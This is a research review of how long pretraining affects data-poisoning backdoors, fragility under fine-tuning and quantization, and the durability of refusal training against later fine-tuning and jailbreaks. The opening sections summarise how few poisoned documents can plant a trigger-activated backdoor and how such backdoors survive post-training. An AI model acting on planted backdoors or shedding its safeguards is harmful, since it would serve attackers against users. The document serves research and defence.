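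Clean data can help a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own. When they added clean examples of the same kind, the models learned the backdoor. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear whether the unusual behavior belongs to the trigger or to the task in general, and clean examples tie it to the trigger. The effect appeared only with a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened it. These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, so they don't show that more web text strengthens a backdoor planted in pretraining.

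A larger dataset also draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant text. Souly and colleagues point out that the attack gets easier if the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant while the number of those places grows.

### Poisoning at a thousand tokens per parameter

The models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch were trained on at most about 40 tokens per parameter. Released models use far more. Among the dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters that *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* covers, the median is 1,040. We don't know whether 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at such ratios.

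One reason for doubt is that poisoned documents would be farther apart in a longer training run. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, one came up about every billion tokens. If 250 were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, there would be one every 60 billion. The *Hubble* runs with early insertions showed that models lose some of what they don't encounter again. Souly and colleagues also found that a different backdoor, which switched the output language, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. The rate depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in, so they couldn't predict it. A high ratio might therefore raise the number of documents an attacker needs. But if a developer reaches that ratio by repeating the data, the model also processes each poisoned document several times.

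Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from their pretraining attacks survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors can survive clean post-training, and more often in larger models. They trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. The most overtrained model was the least affected, but it was also the smallest, so the study can't separate the effect of overtraining from the effect of size.

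Another kind of poisoning showed the opposite trend with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments made models favor one product, person or other named entity over another. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. The trends might differ because a shifted preference shows up in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. But nobody has tested both kinds of attack on the same models.

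The share of bad data does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law in the corrupted share. The law's constants shifted as training went on and as models grew, so a measurement at the compute-optimal point may not hold for the same model after a much longer run.

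A dataset can be 99.999 percent clean and still contain enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors. Clarke and colleagues' results complicate filtering, because a batch of data that has no visible effect when a developer tests it alone may still produce a backdoor once it is mixed with the rest.

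## Why can overtrained models lose more when fine-tuned or compressed?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. They or its users often also compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Both steps change the parameters. In several experiments, the same amount of change did more damage to models that had trained on more text, and some of them ended up worse than versions trained on less. Later work attributes much of this damage to how developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and less of it to the number of tokens.

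### A better base model that is worse after tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint had trained on 40 billion tokens and the last on about 3 trillion. They instruction-tuned each checkpoint on 180,000 instructions and responses, trying seven learning rates for each and keeping the one that gave the best responses.

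Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining text always improved the model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares its responses with those of a reference model, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. They call this effect "catastrophic overtraining", a strong name for losses this small. The fine-tuned 3-trillion-token model was at the same level as the one fine-tuned from the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit.

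The result was more mixed when they taught the model to interpret images. More pretraining kept improving its performance on these tasks, but also made it lose more of its general ability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

Springer and colleagues found no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't show that larger models avoid it. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for that model, whereas the decline in the 1-billion model began at about 2,500. If this ratio determines where the decline starts, a 7-billion model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it.

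Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B comparison is also confounded, because the learning rate fell during the run and later checkpoints therefore had both more training text and a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, they trained their own models with 15 million, 30 million and 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The 30-million-parameter models were trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

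### Why the loss curve turns back up

In the simplest test, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of these small models and measured how much worse they became at predicting ordinary web text. For noise of a given strength, the damage grew steadily with the number of training tokens.

Longer training therefore has two opposing effects on a model that someone later disturbs. It lowers the model's loss before the disturbance, and it increases the damage the disturbance does. Early in training, the loss before the disturbance falls fast enough to outweigh the growing damage. Later, each additional token lowers that loss by less, while the damage keeps growing. Once the damage grows faster than the loss falls, more training makes the disturbed model worse, so its loss plotted against training tokens forms a U. Stronger noise moves the bottom of the U to fewer tokens, and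 with weak noise the bottom may lie beyond the longest training run.

Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. At a given learning rate, fine-tuning moved the parameters about the same distance regardless of how long pretraining had lasted, so the learning rate could be used to measure how much fine-tuning disturbed the model. At high enough learning rates, models with more pretraining ended up worse at predicting web text, and sometimes at the new task too.

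A developer can fine-tune a fragile model more gently, but the model may then learn too little. Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task. On four of the six fine-tuning datasets they show, the 30-million-parameter model still eventually got worse at predicting web text as pretraining increased. On two of the six, it got worse at the new task.

They also derived the U from a toy model, a linear network with two layers of width d that learns one feature of its data after another, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise of variance γ² in the parameters now disturbs that feature as well, which adds 2dγ²σ. The net change in the noisy network's loss is

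(2dγ² − σ) × σ

which is an improvement only if σ is greater than 2dγ². Suppose that 2dγ² is 1.5 and the features have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Learning the first two changes the loss by −10 and −1, but learning the last two raises it by 0.5 each time. Language models are far more complicated than this, but the example shows that the U needs no special property of language or of any fine-tuning dataset.

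### Sharpness and the learning rate

The noise experiments show that fragility grows but don't explain why. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces it to the shape of the loss surface. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the parameters as a position in it, so that training moves the model down into a valley. Sharpness describes how steeply the valley's walls curve upward. Along a direction with curvature h, moving a distance x from the bottom raises the loss by about ½hx². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 if h is 2, and by about 0.1 if h is 20.

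A real model has as many directions as parameters, and the loss curves more in some than in others. Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as the greatest curvature in any direction. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Other researchers use the Hessian's trace, which adds up the curvature over all parameters.

The learning rate limits how sharp a valley the model can settle in. At distance x from the bottom, the slope is hx, so one step with learning rate η moves the model from x to

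x − ηhx = (1 − ηh) × x

If h is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots and lands on the opposite wall, farther from the bottom than before. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp valleys, and halving the rate doubles the sharpness it can settle into. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss, but doing so also removes that protection. The 2/η limit applies to plain gradient descent. Language models train on random batches with more complex update rules, and Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this kind of training behaves the same way.

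True sharpness takes too much computation to measure in a large model, so Rofin and colleagues added a little random noise to the parameters and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Springer and colleagues had used a similar test, so the two studies partly measure the same thing. The new evidence shows when sharpness rises. The developers of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion) kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed high learning rate, forgetting (the loss of general ability) jumped at the same point in pretraining.

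### Is the number of tokens the cause?

A very high ratio of training tokens to parameters is not enough to make a model fragile. Before its learning rate began to fall, SmolLM3 had processed about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. Its sharpness had stayed flat, even though that ratio is higher than the one at which OLMo-1B started to decline. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives the effect, "rather than token budget alone". They say their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

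Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by changing only the schedule. They trained models on the same text with and without lowering the learning rate, then searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each. The 8-billion-parameter model without the decrease had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best alternative, but after fine-tuning its average score was 1.1 points higher. The gain was 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for one of that size trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lowering the rate made the 1-billion-parameter model two to three times as sharp. The gains are small. Every comparison held the number of tokens constant, so the results show that the schedule matters but don't rule out harm from extra tokens.

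The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. The learning rate peaked at the same value and fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained for longer were more fragile. However, the learning rate also fell more slowly in longer runs, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens took 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as one trained on 4 billion. This may have given it more time to settle into a sharp valley.

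The number of training tokens can also affect which learning rate a developer chooses. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, searched for the peak learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For a 60-million-parameter model, the best rate fell from 0.001 at 200 tokens per parameter to 0.0003 at 3,200. Developers who tune for pretraining loss will therefore tend to use lower rates in longer runs, which may make overtrained models sharper even if the extra text does no direct harm.

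Sharpness doesn't fully explain the damage. Springer and colleagues calculated how much damage curvature alone should cause in their 30-million-parameter models, and found that large disturbances caused considerably more. Watts and colleagues made a similar calculation for 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code, but it usually overestimated the damage. Curvature is a local measure, so it can be a good guide to the effects of small changes but a poor one for large changes.

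### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Compression changes a model without new training data. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and quantization compresses the model by rounding the parameters to a small set of values that take fewer bits each. Four bits allow 16 values, and three bits allow 8. If a group of parameters ranges from −0.75 to 0.75, 16 evenly spaced values lie 0.1 apart, so 0.237 becomes 0.25 and no parameter moves by more than 0.05. With 8 values, the largest possible error is about 0.11.

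Practical methods round parameters in small groups, often of 128, and store a separate scale for each group. The widely used method GPTQ also runs sample text through the model and rounds the parameters so that each layer's output changes as little as possible. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. The smaller model often runs faster too, because the chip fetches less data from memory.

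Rounding disturbs the parameters much as noise does, and the first studies found that it hurts overtrained models more. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models, most of them with 30 million to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens. For models trained in 16 bits and then rounded to P bits, they fitted this formula to the increase in loss:

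added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

Here a, b, c and C are positive constants from the fit. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter, and each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. As in the noise experiments, training on more text eventually makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this at the highest token-to-parameter ratios they tested.

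They also found that models trained with low-precision parameters lost less from later rounding, because training had already adapted them to it. In all these experiments, the team measured only loss on text and didn't test the models on tasks.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from existing models. Its authors quantized checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, which gave them over 1,500 quantized versions. The checkpoints had trained on up to 206 billion tokens. Their fitted law is

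added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

The table shows their forecasts of how much text a model can be trained on before quantization adds 0.2 to its loss. That increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 18 percent.

| Parameters | Tokens before 4-bit rounding adds 0.2 | Tokens before 3-bit rounding adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.11 trillion |
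| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 0.30 trillion |
| 70 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 405 billion | 48 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

Under both laws, more text and fewer parameters increase the damage, but the laws differ on the effect of scale. Making a model ten times larger at the same ratio of tokens to parameters leaves the damage about the same under the first law and doubles it under the second. Most of the table is also a long extrapolation from 206 billion tokens. The paper expected models trained on up to 100 trillion tokens by 2025 or 2026 and warned that low-bit quantization might not work well for them. Among models with disclosed token counts, even Alibaba's Qwen 3 used only 36 trillion.

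### The reply from training dynamics

Both quantization studies had the same weakness as the OLMo-1B comparison, because the models trained on more text also had different learning-rate histories. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined this with hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, including models with up to 32 billion parameters and training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues later found that estimated sharpness in the same model follows nearly the same curve.

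They then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and made several finished versions by lowering the rate after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did about the same damage to all of them.

They also repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, the damage again grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate and a short decrease at the end, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. This is strong evidence that the first scaling laws attributed to data much of the damage caused by the schedule. Data still plays some role, since the smaller model became more fragile with more text, and the damage rose slightly in the larger one even while the learning rate was constant.

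If training choices cause much of the damage, developers can reduce it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, among models with similar loss before rounding, those trained at a higher learning rate degraded less when rounded. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints also helped. For the 160-million-parameter model, an average of checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate was slightly worse at full precision than the versions whose learning rate had been lowered, but better than all of them after 3-bit rounding.

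Later training stages also affect how much a model loses when compressed. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the damage from rounding, training on general reasoning increased it, and tuning on instructions and human preferences reduced it again. The number of pretraining tokens per parameter is therefore a poor guide to how well a finished model will tolerate compression.

### Training for a flatter valley

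Watts and colleagues, a group that includes several of the researchers who first described catastrophic overtraining, tested whether developers can prevent the problem during pretraining. Their starting point is an approximation for small changes:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of movement

Gentler fine-tuning moves the parameters a shorter distance, while sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method from 2020, aims to reduce the curvature of the loss. At each step, the training program calculates the slope of the loss and moves the parameters a short distance uphill. It calculates the slope again there, then returns to the starting point and uses the second slope for the update. In a sharp valley, the slope is steep even a short way up, so these updates steer the model toward flatter regions. The second calculation roughly doubles the compute for each step.

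Researchers compared SAM with AdamW, the usual optimizer, on models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and 100 to 3,200 tokens per parameter. In one comparison, they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code until both had learned the code equally well. The loss on general text rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model and by only 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text. It also remained when the models had equal pretraining loss, so it didn't come only from slower training.

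Using SAM only in the last 10 percent of the run, while the learning rate was falling, kept much of the benefit and required about 10 percent more compute. Ordinary changes to the learning-rate schedule also helped. Among the 60-million-parameter models, the one that forgot least had its learning rate lowered over only the last 5 percent of training, the shortest period the team tried, although lowering it over the last 20 percent gave the lowest pretraining loss.

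For a larger test, they took an OLMo-2 model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had forgotten 22 to 35 percent less on two mathematics datasets and one of general instructions. It had no advantage on a music dataset, and the researchers don't know why. They also rounded both versions to 4 bits without fine-tuning them:

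| Test | AdamW, 16 bits | AdamW, 4 bits | SAM, 16 bits | SAM, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math problems) | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| MMLU | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 55.1 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

Rounding reduced the AdamW model's GSM8K score by half and the SAM model's by about a sixth. Watts and colleagues report that the SAM model lost 40 percent less on average, but GSM8K accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the two quantized models. On the other nine tests, their scores are within two points of each other, and the SAM model scores lower on DROP. Small errors may add up on GSM8K because a math problem requires many correct steps in a row. With only one pair of models, we can't tell how much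 of the gap is due to chance.

Someone who downloads a finished model can't change how it was pretrained but can still fine-tune it more carefully. Rofin and colleagues tuned four one-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them at points where they had fitted the new data equally well. The models tuned at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment but switched gradually from pretraining text to instructions, or kept mixing in some pretraining text throughout. With either method, longer pretraining hurt the models' performance less than it did with an abrupt switch.

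### How general the effect is

Developers routinely fine-tune and quantize heavily overtrained models, and the results are good enough for wide use. Llama 3 8B, trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, became the basis for many fine-tuned and 4-bit versions. Alibaba turned even its smallest Qwen 3 model, trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, into a working assistant. These releases would have failed if long pretraining regularly ruined models for fine-tuning or quantization. The models may still have lost a few percent in performance, but nobody outside the companies can fine-tune a version whose pretraining stopped earlier and compare the two.

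The experiments also provide less evidence about compute-optimal models than the term "overtraining" might imply. Springer and colleagues compared versions of the same model trained on 1,500, 2,300 and 3,000 tokens per parameter, all far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. The decline therefore shows that a developer can train a small model on too many tokens, but not that a model of that size would do better after tuning if its developer had stopped at 20 tokens per parameter. In the experiments where Roberts and colleagues did include models near that ratio, overtrained models kept their advantage in repeated sampling after fine-tuning.

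None of these studies compared a small overtrained model with a larger one of equal ability, which is the choice a developer may face. As a rough estimate, the law fitted to Pythia implies that 4-bit rounding would do about 3.5 times as much damage to the 65-billion-parameter model trained on 26 trillion tokens as to the 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss. Given the results for SmolLM3, the true difference could be much smaller under a good schedule.

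The evidence that fine-tuning leads to an actual decline comes from models with at most about a billion parameters. The quantization results cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the schedule explains most of the pattern in those results. Watts and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning or preference tuning, which shape much of a modern assistant's behavior. These studies measured general ability and text prediction, not refusals or other safety behavior. Models learn safety behavior mostly after pretraining and could lose it in a different way.

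## Does safety training hold less well in a model trained on more data?

Developers use far less text to teach a model to refuse harmful requests than to pretrain it. If pretraining takes 15 trillion tokens and safety training takes 100 million, pretraining uses 150,000 times as much text. Later training, even on harmless data, may bring back behavior learned in pretraining, and a longer pretraining run may make that behavior harder to overcome.

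Some experiments suggest that safety training holds less well in models trained on more data, but most of them used tasks that only resemble safety training. The experiment closest to a direct test suggests the opposite. The content of the pretraining text also makes a large difference.

### The argument from compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expressed the worry mathematically. A model that predicts text well can compress it, because likely tokens take fewer bits to encode. Training one model on several datasets is therefore like compressing them all with one shared code. If the code has limited capacity, it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best.

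In their theory, D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ a still smaller dataset that the developer adds later. The ratio k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of different texts follow a heavy-tailed distribution, and prove that as D₃ grows,

rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × k × rate of change for D₁

where both rates describe how well the model compresses each dataset. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, later training affects the fit to the safety data on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more, and call the property elasticity.

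The theorem compares the two datasets with each other, so it doesn't show that safety training becomes more fragile as pretraining grows. In the formulas at the end of the proof, when k is large, the rate for the pretraining data is proportional to 1/k² and the rate for the safety data is proportional to 1/k. With D₂ and D₃ fixed, doubling the pretraining text cuts the pretraining rate to a quarter and the safety rate to a half. The ratio between them doubles, as the theorem requires, but the safety data is affected less than before.

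The theory also treats all the data as one pool, so it doesn't account for the order of training, but a real model gets its safety training near the end. k depends on the amount of text, not on model size or tokens per parameter. If the 65-billion-parameter overtrained model and the 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model of equal predicted loss had the same safety data, their values of k would differ by a factor of 6.8.

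### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects, one of which is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. To test for resistance, they fine-tuned Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a version after each part. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training back toward an earlier version gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was for Llama 3 8B on general instructions, with a loss of 0.227 going back and 0.323 going forward. On safety data the gaps were often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B. The earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull toward the original behavior.

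Rebound means that a model with more alignment training loses its alignment faster when later training pushes in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues tested this mainly by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity scores dropped faster and ended lower. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers in conversation.

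Ji and colleagues then tested what makes rebound stronger. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores dropped faster at first and more slowly later. To vary the amount of pretraining, they used checkpoints of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and scores dropped faster for later checkpoints. They found the same trend on movie reviews at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens, so the TinyLlama tests cover about 90 to 2,700 tokens per parameter. They present these results as curves and don't estimate how much rebound each additional trillion tokens causes.

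### Does rebound measure safety?

Writing positive movie reviews is a poor proxy for refusing harmful requests. The conversation task is closer, but several of the additional checks, including the TinyLlama checkpoints below 2 trillion tokens, used only reviews. Rebound also occurred in reverse, with models that first learned to write negative reviews reverting quickly when trained on positive ones. The models therefore return toward earlier behavior of any kind, which is a safety problem only if that behavior was harmful.

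The results on size also make it unlikely that tokens per parameter alone determine rebound. If the Qwen models had similar amounts of training text, the largest had the fewest tokens per parameter, yet it rebounded most. Of two equally capable models, the overtrained one has more pretraining text, which should increase rebound, and fewer parameters, which should reduce it. We can't tell from Ji and colleagues' results which effect would be larger.

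The TinyLlama comparison holds model size constant, but later checkpoints are also more capable. They may have had a lower learning rate too, and a lower learning rate explained much of the fragility in the studies of fine-tuning and rounding.

Most customers who fine-tune a model want to teach it something unrelated to safety. In that case, more safety training can make the safety behavior last longer, whereas in Ji and colleagues' tests it made the behavior fade faster. In *LoX* (2025), researchers gave models different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math. Afterward, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, was 33 percent for the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15 percent for the one trained on 65,600.

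Modest evidence supports the idea that models drift back toward their pretrained state. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmless examples. When the examples were chosen at random, the attack success rate rose from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. When they were chosen because they called for medium-sized changes to the parameters, it rose only to 4.9 percent, and the model's predictions stayed closer to the safety-trained model's and farther from the pretrained model's. The drift therefore also depends on the fine-tuning data. Bach and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so their results don't show whether more pretraining increases the drift.

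### One model after 49 billion and 4 trillion tokens

No published study appears to have measured safety behavior while varying only tokens per parameter. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) come closest in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, though they were mainly interested in the last stretch of pretraining. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B trained on 49 billion tokens and trained several copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Every copy then got the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same preference training on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The preference training aimed at helpfulness, so any loss of refusals was a side effect.

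After instruction tuning, the copy trained on ordinary web text refused an average of 89.5 percent of harmful requests across three sets of prompts. Preference training reduced this by 32.2 points, to about 57 percent. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens, the web-text copy refused 99.7, 70.9 and 84.7 percent of the prompts in the three sets after preference training, or 85 percent on average. Preference training could therefore have lowered its refusal rate by at most about 15 points.

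The checkpoint with eighty times as much pretraining therefore had a smaller drop in refusals, the opposite of the feared effect. The comparison is rough, though. The early checkpoint was very weak, scoring close to guessing on MMLU, so the difference may come from capability. Its averages also leave out some prompts that overlapped with the safety text, while the late checkpoint's averages include them. A higher refusal rate is not always better either, since a model can refuse harmless requests.

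This result disagrees with the TinyLlama curves, and neither experiment isolates the ratio of training text to parameters. Any claim that overtraining itself weakens or strengthens safety training is therefore an inference.

### The last stretch of pretraining

Lu and colleagues' main finding is that a model kept more of its refusal behavior through preference training when its final 500 million tokens before instruction tuning were safety text rather than web text. The safety text contained descriptions of harmful scenarios, along with unsafe responses that were then criticized or revised. After instruction tuning, the safety-text copy's refusal rate was 88.2 percent, no higher than the web-text copy's. Preference training then lowered it by 24.0 points, compared with 32.2 for the web-text copy and 37.8 for a copy without the extra training. Standard tests after instruction tuning did not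 show this difference, so a developer who tests only at that stage would miss it.

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a similar effect. Both copies learned to find greatest common divisors about equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. Most of the protection disappeared when the researchers trained on safety text first and filtered web text second. Mathematical text gave no protection, and general writing about values and AI behavior gave no consistent protection. The contrast between web and safety text also appeared in a second model, Pythia-1B.

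The benefit shrank when the same 500 million tokens came after a longer run:

| Earlier pretraining | Final stretch as a share of it | Refusals saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

This supports a narrower worry, that a fixed amount of corrective text has less influence after a longer run. Shrinking the final stretch at the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave a similar result, with almost no effect from 5 million tokens of safety text and a clear effect from 50 million. If the effect depends on the relative share of safety text, a developer would need 40 billion tokens of it to reach 1 percent after a 4-trillion-token run. But the model at 4 trillion tokens also lost fewer refusals to begin with, so there were fewer losses for the safety text to prevent. The middle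 result is also uncertain, since it varied by 4.5 points between repeated runs.

The protection had costs. The safety-text copy refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on a set of general tests.

### Teaching safety throughout pretraining

If pretraining habits tend to return, developers can try to make those habits safer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After instruction tuning with safety examples, models with ordinary and with safety-oriented pretraining both resisted nearly all the harmful requests in the tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math and measured the attack success rate again:

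| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the facts but explained the dangers or historical context. Moral education consisted of articles about why certain acts are harmful. The researchers also marked harmful passages with a warning tag, which lets an operator steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the tag. This brought the rate down to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they added the tag only in instruction tuning.

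Only removing harmful text made matters slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A model can also derive harmful answers from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), using an invented world of drugs and health effects. They removed every text that named a drug as a means of causing harm, but kept descriptions of side effects. After safety training and then harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers to 43.2 percent of the test requests. Removing the descriptions of side effects as well brought this close to zero, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73 to 54 percent. When they instead kept the descriptions and inserted short safety judgments throughout the pretraining text, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.2 percent and accuracy was 75 percent.

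Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, asked whether such lessons work better with a larger training budget. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some models trained on the reflections from the start, and others only near the end. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens (59 per parameter), while the larger ones had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens (167 per parameter).

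In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, starting the reflections early reduced risky choices more than starting them late. The difference was about 4 points in the smaller models and 19 points in the larger ones. On a hard test of the written values, the advantage of starting early grew from 7 points in the smaller models to 14 in the larger ones. But against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, late reflections worked as well as early ones or slightly better at both scales.

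The larger models were also trained on more text, both in total and per parameter, so the gains can't be attributed to overtraining. The researchers also measured values from the probabilities that models gave to multiple-choice answers, which may differ from how the models act. Still, a longer run can give a developer more opportunities to teach the desired values, so it doesn't have to work against safety training.

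Refusals were less durable than values in these experiments. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The models with early reflections still kept their lead on the tests of values. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the attack success rate back to about 2 percent for every model. If this works at larger scales, a developer who controls the later training can protect refusals with a little extra data, however long pretraining lasted.

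### Jailbreaks and model size

An overtrained model is smaller than a compute-optimal one of the same ability, so its resistance to jailbreaks may also depend on its size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the effect of size mostly on classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. An automated attack changed the input until the model gave the wrong answer.

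Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably more robust. Among Pythia models that judged movie reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size mattered less among Qwen2.5 models than among Pythia models. Howe and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is Qwen2.5's huge pretraining set, which has 18 trillion tokens and includes much synthetic text. If so, overtraining might partly make up for a small model's lack of robustness, but they didn't test this.

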